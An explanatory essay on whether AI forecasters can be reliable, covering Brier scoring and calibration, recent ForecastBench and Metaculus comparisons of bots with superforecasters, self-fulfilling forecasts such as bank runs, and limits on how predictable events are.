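# Could advanced AI make forecasts reliable, or only self-fulfilling?

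## What makes a forecast reliable, and how a forecast can affect its subject

A forecast states in advance what will happen, or how likely it is to happen. Experts, statistical models and betting markets have long supplied forecasts. In the past few years, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to do so too, and the best now do about as well as the most accurate people on some public tests. These models might therefore provide cheap, dependable forecasts on almost any subject. They also raise an old problem, because people act on forecasts they believe, and their actions can make a forecast come true or fail. Both issues depend on what it means for a forecast to be reliable, which can be defined fairly exactly for probability forecasts.

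### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives a number between 0% and 100% for a defined event by a defined date. "Bird flu could get worse this winter" is too vague to turn out wrong. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, lists a more precise question from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting: will the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report 10,000 or more cases of H5 avian influenza before 1 January 2026? A forecaster who says 3% has taken a definite position, and anyone can look up the answer after that date.

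A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may have been sound, since three such days in ten should be dry. Scorers therefore average over many forecasts. The standard method comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to hedge, or to announce whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His alternative, now known as the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer every time.

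Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on five days, and it rains on four of them. On another five days she gives it a 10% chance, and it rains on one. Her forecast was 0.1 away from the outcome on eight of the ten days and 0.9 away on the other two. The squares of these errors add up to 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70, nearly all of it from the two misses. Her Brier score is the average over the ten days, 0.17.

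Squaring also solves Brier's problem with hedging. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and announces *f*. Her penalty is (1 − *f*)² if it rains and *f*² if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is therefore *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Her choice of *f* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so she does best by announcing what she believes. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for announcing 50%, and 0.30 for announcing 100%.

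Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a rule as proper if the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability distribution of the outcome. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

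### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecaster in the example was slightly overconfident, because it rained on 80% of the days when she gave a 90% chance of rain. Brier published a worse case from a set of 85 real rain forecasts. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

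People who act on forecasts have good reason to want them calibrated. Someone deciding whether to pour concrete or cancel a flight chooses based on the stated probability of bad weather, and if the stated probabilities run too high, they will cancel too often. Foster and Hart show that for any such decision, the calibration error, measured in the decision's gains and losses, equals the decision-maker's regret from having acted on the stated probabilities.

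But a forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. It rained on five of the ten days in the example, so a forecaster who said 50% every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster needs to know only the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) makes the same point about sports betting. If every game has a winner and a loser, a market that gave each team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would provide no information about which team will win. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each game and was wrong in 1% of games would be less well calibrated but far more useful.

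Foster and Hart also recall a 1998 result that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Such a procedure requires no understanding of the weather or anything else. Their earlier paper, *Calibeating* (2022), concludes that expertise should be tested by the Brier score rather than by calibration.

The Brier score can do this job because it is a sum of two parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by the number announced. The calibration part is the squared gap between that number and the share of events in the group that happened, averaged over all forecasts. What remains is the refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. If a share *q* of the events in a group happened, the group contributes *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 when the events all went the same way and 0.25 when they split evenly. For the same ten days:

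| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five days, 10% on the other five | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 80% on the first five, 20% on the others | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% on every wet day, 0% on every dry day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster in the first row easily beats the calibrated one in the third. Fixing her scale would gain her only 0.01. Any larger improvement has to come from telling wet days and dry days apart more sharply. A reliable forecaster therefore needs both things: numbers that mean what they say, and different numbers for likely and unlikely events. Brier had seen this too, and remarked that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the two ends of the scale. Ten actual forecasts in his paper, with rain on three of the ten occasions, scored 0.095, where a flat 30% every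 time would have scored 0.21. (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, so his printed figures are twice as large.)

### The 0 to 100 index

Few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.17 is good. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced a more readable version called the Brier Index, which ForecastBench now uses as its main measure. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 100%, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 0%. The forecaster in the table who said 80% and 20% would score 60%.

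A forecaster with an index of 60 has done as well as someone who gave 60% to every event that happened and 40% to every event that did not. This does not mean the forecaster was right 60% of the time. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not has the direction right every time, but has an index of 51.

Unlike the Brier score, the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. This distortion shrinks quickly with more questions and is already slight with ten independent ones. ForecastBench scores each entrant on hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so the ranking is the same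 as under the Brier score.

A larger problem is that an index of 50, the score for answering 50% every time, is not always the right baseline. Suppose one event in ten happens in a set of questions. A forecaster who knows only that, and answers 10% every time, has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70. The raw number therefore depends heavily on the questions. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with the question of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench tries to correct for this by estimating how hard each question is, then reducing the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones. Each round has 500 questions, half generated from data series such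 as share prices and inflation expectations and half taken from prediction platforms. All of them concern events still in the future when the forecasts are submitted, so, as *ForecastBench* (2024) stresses, a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data.

### Superforecasters and AI forecasters

ForecastBench uses superforecasters as its human benchmark. These are people whose records in forecasting tournaments put them among the most accurate. The word comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found, in Harford's summary, that they did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, and described them with Dan Gardner in the 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

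An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that produces probability forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one leading system, from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, gathers forecasts from several models, and gives their reasoning to another model, which produces the final probability.

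### Rain and bank runs

Brier had the advantage of studying weather forecasts, which have no effect on whether it rains. They do affect people, who take umbrellas or postpone picnics, so a forecast that "many picnickers will get soaked tomorrow" might well fail because the picnickers heard it. A forecast can affect its own accuracy only if people's reactions to it can affect the event it predicts.

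A forecast of a bank's failure can help cause it. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part at hand, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagines a flourishing bank in 1932 that collapses within days because enough depositors believe a false rumour that it is insolvent. He contrasts this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's orbit. A footnote mentions the opposite case, in which a prophecy changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

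Real cases are less clear than the parable. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to US regulators with concerns about the viability of IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, and the letter became public. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), IndyMac's regulator, said the immediate cause was the run that followed the letter. Schumer replied that the letter contained nothing new and the trouble had been building for years. He told reporters that the regulator had been "asleep at the switch" and that the administration was blaming the person who had reported the problem (Sun Journal, 2008).

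There is evidence for both accounts. IndyMac was already in poor shape. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal regulators seize crippled IndyMac Bank* that 8.86% of its loans were delinquent by that March, up from 1.51% a year earlier. But John Reich, the head of the regulator, openly wondered whether the bank would have failed without the run, and said it was unclear whether its recent cutbacks would have saved it.

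Suppose an analyst had published, on the day of the letter, a 90% forecast that IndyMac would close within a month. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.01, which is excellent. The score would be the same whether the analyst had read the loan book correctly and the bank would have failed anyway, or the forecast itself had caused depositors to withdraw their money. Merton saw that the prophet in such a case points to the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

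A longer record of accurate forecasts does not show whether the forecaster predicted the outcomes or influenced them. Suppose 20% of a class of shaky banks fail when there is no public warning, but 90% fail after a trusted forecaster publishes a 90% chance of failure. A forecaster who privately predicts 20% for each bank is calibrated and can expect a Brier score of 0.16. A trusted forecaster who publishes 90% is equally calibrated and can expect a better score, 0.09, without knowing anything more about the banks.

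The proof that honesty minimises the expected Brier score assumed that *p*, the chance of the event, stays fixed while the forecaster chooses *f*. That assumption holds for rain but fails for the bank, because *p* moves when *f* is published. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) concludes that a predictor whose outputs affect outcomes can do well either by learning how the world works at present or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict. The outcomes alone may not show which has happened. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes forecasts that influence events so that they turn out just as predicted, and an observer with only the data would take the forecaster for a very good one with no influence at all.

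This problem probably does not affect most of today's test results. For example, ForecastBench has asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming record a month later, and a language model's answer is unlikely to have affected whether anyone broke it. The problem grows as forecasts reach more people and as those people have more power to cause or prevent the event. When forecasts affect events, a good score no longer shows that the forecaster predicted what would have happened anyway. Showing that would also require knowing what would have happened if the forecaster had given a different forecast or none, which a record of forecasts and outcomes does not include.

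## How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as top human forecasters on two public tests that use questions about future events. One is ForecastBench, and the other is a series of tournaments in which the forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with a team of its best human forecasters. The leading AI entries do much more than ask a language model a question, and the extra steps account for a good part of their accuracy.

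### How an AI forecaster works

Cassi AI's system, the top AI entry on ForecastBench in July 2026, follows the steps outlined earlier. It breaks a question into sub-questions, runs searches, gets forecasts from several models, and uses a final model to weigh their reasoning. For the bird flu question, the sub-questions might be how many cases the US has recorded so far and how fast the count is rising. The system filters out irrelevant or outdated material before any model makes a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports that Cassi has kept this design since January and improved how the system gathers and organises information.

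A research group at the investment firm Bridgewater built a similar system and tested its parts separately. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that search matters a great deal and works best when the model can base each query on the results of the last one. When they removed search, the system's Brier score on live questions became 3.6 times worse, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field by Metaculus.

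Their system researches each question several times from scratch, because single runs are unstable and may miss a key article or settle on the wrong base rate. Averaging the forecasts helps because the Brier penalty for an average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual penalties. Suppose one run gives an event 60%, another gives it 90%, and the event happens. The Brier penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the averaged forecast of 75% has a penalty of 0.0625.

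When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read the forecasts from all the runs and choose a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor model that looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches again to settle them, for instance by checking a disputed fact.

The last step corrects language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. They may answer 60% when 85% would be right. A standard correction called Platt scaling moves their forecasts away from 50%. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a fixed power, which the designers estimate from past questions. With a power of two, a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes about 69% (odds of 9 to 4), 90% becomes about 99%, and 50% doesn't change. On yes-or-no Metaculus questions, this kind of correction lowered the bots'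 Brier scores by 0.016 on average. It improves only the calibration part of the score.

Metaculus also runs plain bots as a baseline for more elaborate designs. A plain bot searches once for news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines through a language model five times, and combines the answers. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. In the second quarter of 2025, the best plain bot came second out of 96 in the bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best one came 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that in fall 2025 a good design improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general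 models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems in November.

The 15 best prize-winning bots in the fall 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### ForecastBench

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, which Bastani and colleagues found to be the best model at the time. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute no longer found a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters.

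The institute reported this as p-values. Each is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and all four are well above that. A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because there may be too few questions to tell them apart. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

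AI systems reached this level first on "dataset" questions, the half generated from data series. They matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Language models have an advantage here because the work is largely looking up data and calculating base rates. The other half, "market" questions, more often concern one-off events, and the institute considers them a better test of human-like skill. In July it reported that Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and that Cassi's was the first named AI entry to do so.

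For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the platform's own probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. On a prediction market, this probability comes from the price. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by submitting the probability it was given. The table gives Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026, where higher is better.

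| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own untuned models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

When the untuned models weren't given the price, they did little better than answering 50% every time. Giving them the price improved their forecasts a lot, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged.

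The general public fell behind earlier. The median forecast from a group of ordinary people once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus recruits ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform and compares their combined forecast on new questions with that of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 99 questions went to both teams. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' answers.

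The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported the first result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported the latest.

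| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.247 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

These scores are easier to judge as probabilities. If the professionals gave 80% to what happened, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 65%. A score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 79.8%. The professionals have won every season, but their last two leads are too small to distinguish from chance. (The spring p-value comes from a one-sided test, which asks only whether the professionals were better. A two-sided test like the summer one would give about 0.49.)

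The 95% confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Where the professionals gave 80%, that range corresponds to the bots giving between 76% and 82%. So the professionals could still have a modest advantage that 99 questions are too few to detect. The change since mid-2025 is far too large to dismiss as sampling error.

Individual professionals have kept more of a lead over the bots than their team has. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In summer, four did. Combining forecasts therefore seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. But it works only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than a team of the best ten bots.

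Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the platform's users. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

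The Cup is weaker evidence than the series against professionals, because many of the spring entrants answered only some of the questions, which can make a bot's rank look better than it is. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd out of 1,130 that season, but it was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has equalled the best human forecasters. But de Neufville does describe language models as close to those forecasters, having written a year earlier that they could not compete with them on social and political questions.

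### A human benchmark from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to the ForecastBench comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

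The institute accepts part of this, and warned in its July announcement that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. On market questions, the extrapolation subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on a different set of questions. Comparing these two margins makes sense only if the market was about as hard to beat in both periods.

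The published index can also mislead when scores from different dates are compared. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were still those from 2024. Dominus attributes the fall to the scale, which shifts as the question pool gets harder. Cassi's small lead over the superforecasters does not depend on this shift, because both scores are rescaled in the same way.

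A new round of human forecasts would settle much of the dispute. The institute announced one for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. For now, the best answer to the objection is the Metaculus series, in which bots have almost caught up with professionals who answer current questions and can talk to one another. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus in support of its position because the professionals were winning "by a large margin". They did so in the results up to mid-2025, but not in the two seasons since.

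Some recent evidence suggests that superforecasters can still beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. A Republican win there would make the scores 0.108 and 0.130. But the races were not independent tests, because the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in several close states, and one national swing could have improved their scores in all of them. The comparison also did not include an AI system.

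### Lucky winners and copied prices

When hundreds of systems enter a contest, some will do well by luck. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. About 90 entries could plausibly have been no better or worse than the market. In that case, chance alone would put about two of them clearly ahead, which matches the two that were, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

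Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve separate treatment because other people had publicly named them before the August analysis. Tested individually, they beat the market with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but less well for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it had come top on market questions, and the August analysis probably used many of the same forecasts. Any luck that put Cassi at the top in July would then have counted in its favour again.

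Metaculus has a better safeguard. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer, then compares the teams on a separate set, so luck on the first set does not inflate the bots' scores in the comparison.

A system might match the superforecasters on market questions through luck, or by relying on the prices it is given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The newer leaders may do more than repeat prices, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who did only that.

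Dominus's test did set a high bar. ForecastBench measures forecasts on market questions against the market price on the day they are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. Some systems may have looked up a newer price for themselves, so we can't tell where a forecast close to the market price came from. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Still, the finding limits what the ForecastBench result can support, because matching the superforecasters there means improving a little on a good forecast that someone else has already made.

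AI forecasters seem to have useful information that market prices don't already reflect. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone. However, these were past questions, and search results can accidentally reveal their outcomes. The researchers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. Their live test covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system and the market differed in accuracy.

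The Financial Times ran another test on past events, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI system did as well as the market but no better, and that its forecast for one 2026 meeting, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the cut of September 2025, the superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the sample is small, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. An AI forecast adds little to the price where a busy market already exists, and is more useful on the many questions that no market covers.

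### What the tests cover

Most of the questions are about events a few weeks or months away and have a precise rule for deciding the answer. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions, all of which resolved between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. Just over half had yes-or-no answers, and two thirds of those resolved "no". ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, and about half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little to add.

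Questions like these suit AI systems, which can read far more than a person can in the same time. De Neufville says Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results from Ethiopian government documents for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. De Neufville thinks a language model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. The systems still can't open some web pages and sometimes make mistakes with probability.

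Good Judgment complains that its clients ask different kinds of questions from those on ForecastBench. It cites two of the benchmark's market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend on well-kept statistics, although market questions are the half of the benchmark meant to require more judgement. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse. The company says language models have not equalled superforecasters in this work, but it describes its own sample as small. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs.

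Long-range questions are the hardest to test. The strongest evidence for AI forecasters comes from tournaments in 2026, so it cannot yet include any resolved questions about 2030.

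## How much further accuracy could rise

The argument for expecting reliable AI forecasts is that much of the error in human forecasts comes from evidence the forecaster never saw, bias, and lack of effort, and AI can reduce all three cheaply. Under this argument, AI's scores have been rising and should soon pass the best that people can do. The evidence for the earlier steps is fairly good, but the conclusion is harder to judge because it depends on how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

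### Evidence, bias and effort

AI has clearly made researching a forecast faster and cheaper. In July Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Nobody will know until 2040 which forecast was best, but the answers are so close that the AI doesn't seem to have learned much from its extra reading that the superforecaster didn't already know.

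Language models forecast better with more evidence and more practice. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to forecast and let it consult old news articles. The articles improved its forecasts a lot, even though the newest ones dated from a month before the answer was due. For training, the researchers had other models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with known answers. The trained model then matched much larger commercial models on questions about events from May to August 2025.

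Training also reduced bias, meaning the model's probabilities became better calibrated, but this depended on the reward. Calibration got worse when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and the model explored too little on hard questions when they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, so they rewarded both.

These results support the claim that AI can cut avoidable error cheaply. But they compare AI systems with one another, so they don't show how much avoidable error the best human forecasters still make.

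### The lowest possible score

Some error would remain even if a forecaster made no mistakes. Let *q* be the probability of an event given all the available information. By the same algebra as before, a forecaster who announces *f* has an expected Brier score of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Removing bias and working harder can bring *f* closer to *q*, which at best shrinks the first term to zero. The second term is therefore the lowest expected score possible with that information. It is 0.25 when *q* is 50%, 0.21 when *q* is 70%, and 0.09 when *q* is 90%.

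This floor is called the event's irreducible uncertainty, a slightly misleading name because new information can lower it. Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of approval, and a forecaster then obtains an unpublished trial report. Two times in three, such a report would be good and raise the chance to 95%, and otherwise it would be bad and lower the chance to 20%. These average to 70%, as they must if the first forecast was right. The floor falls from 0.21 to 0.0475 after a good report and to 0.16 after a bad one. The weighted average is 0.085, so the report removes more than half of the uncertainty on average.

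In general, new information lowers the expected floor by the variance of the updated probability. In the example, this variance is ⅔ × 0.25² + ⅓ × 0.5² = 0.125, the difference between 0.21 and 0.085. A report that could not change the forecast would not lower the floor. A particular piece of news can raise the floor, for instance by moving a forecast from 90% to 50%, but on average the floor cannot go up.

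AI could beat people either by making better use of what everyone knows or by finding things that nobody else has found. Scores alone don't show how much room there is for either. In October 2025 the superforecasters' Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.081. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability would get about the same score if those probabilities were all about 91% or 9%. If they were nearer 98% or 2%, that forecaster would score about 0.02, and most of the superforecasters' error would have been avoidable. Chandak and colleagues accept that there is some limit to how predictable social events are, but say nobody yet knows what it is.

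### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines far outperform people at chess because speed matters there, and that few real-world tasks are like that. They expect most of the error in geopolitical forecasting to be irreducible, so they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools.

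The prediction leaves some room for argument because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a margin would count as meaningful and are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. An AI system that beat people only because its probabilities were better calibrated might not settle whether the prediction was wrong.

In July 2026 Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, reported finding no decisive refutation of this prediction and proposed waiting to see whether the trend in model scores would continue. General-purpose models were gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, a rate that would put them well ahead of the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, already lists the essay's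 predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be.

The best AI systems have so far matched top human forecasters but have not clearly passed them. Wilson found that the change in the bots' score against the Metaculus professionals between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). These results are consistent with either a ceiling on accuracy near the human level or a rising trend that has only just reached that level.

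The trend has been a fairly good guide so far. In October 2025, AI scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, which pointed to parity with superforecasters in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July. If scores kept improving at that rate from Bastani and colleagues' figure of 0.101 for the best model in October 2025, they would reach zero, or perfect foresight, in early 2032. The trend must flatten before then, but we can't tell from past scores when it will.

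Market prices give mixed evidence about how much more accurate forecasts could become. Dominus found no forecaster on ForecastBench that clearly beat them, as we would expect if prices were already close to the lowest achievable error. But in Bridgewater's test on past questions, adding an AI forecast to the market price improved accuracy, which could not happen if the price already reflected all available information.

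### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists ran into this kind of limit when they tried to predict how individual lives would turn out. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, describe a 2017 contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a study of thousands of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, the children and their teachers, and visited the families' homes.

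Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had done job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families so that contestants could build their models, then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

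The 160 teams that submitted valid entries did poorly. The organisers used a measure that gives 1 to a perfect forecaster and 0 to one who predicts the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, 0.05 means the best Brier score was only about 5% lower than the score from always predicting the base rate.

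A simple statistical model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a close substitute, measured at age nine.

The contestants used many different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two entries furthest apart were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, such as those who lost their home or had a child with unusually high or low grades. Combining the entries therefore helped little. This suggests that the main limit was the information in the file rather than the skill of the contestants. Agreement between forecasters, as on the question about colds, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasters with the same evidence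 may all be missing the same thing.

The contest is now old, and it doesn't set a limit for AI systems that can search for new facts. The file excluded genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and Salganik and colleagues warn that other data, outcomes or groups might give different results. But some information could not have been in any such file. Records that stop when a child is nine won't show that a parent fell ill three years later. In a follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families in depth and concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

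### Weather, rare events, discoveries and opponents

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. *As good as it gets?* (2024) gives this as the reason forecasting the weather more than two weeks ahead is virtually impossible. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measured the starting conditions ten times more precisely, their forecasts would stay useful for less than seven extra days, because the error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. Another tenfold improvement would add the same number of days. Beyond that range, even an excellent forecaster can offer little more than the base rate for the time of year.

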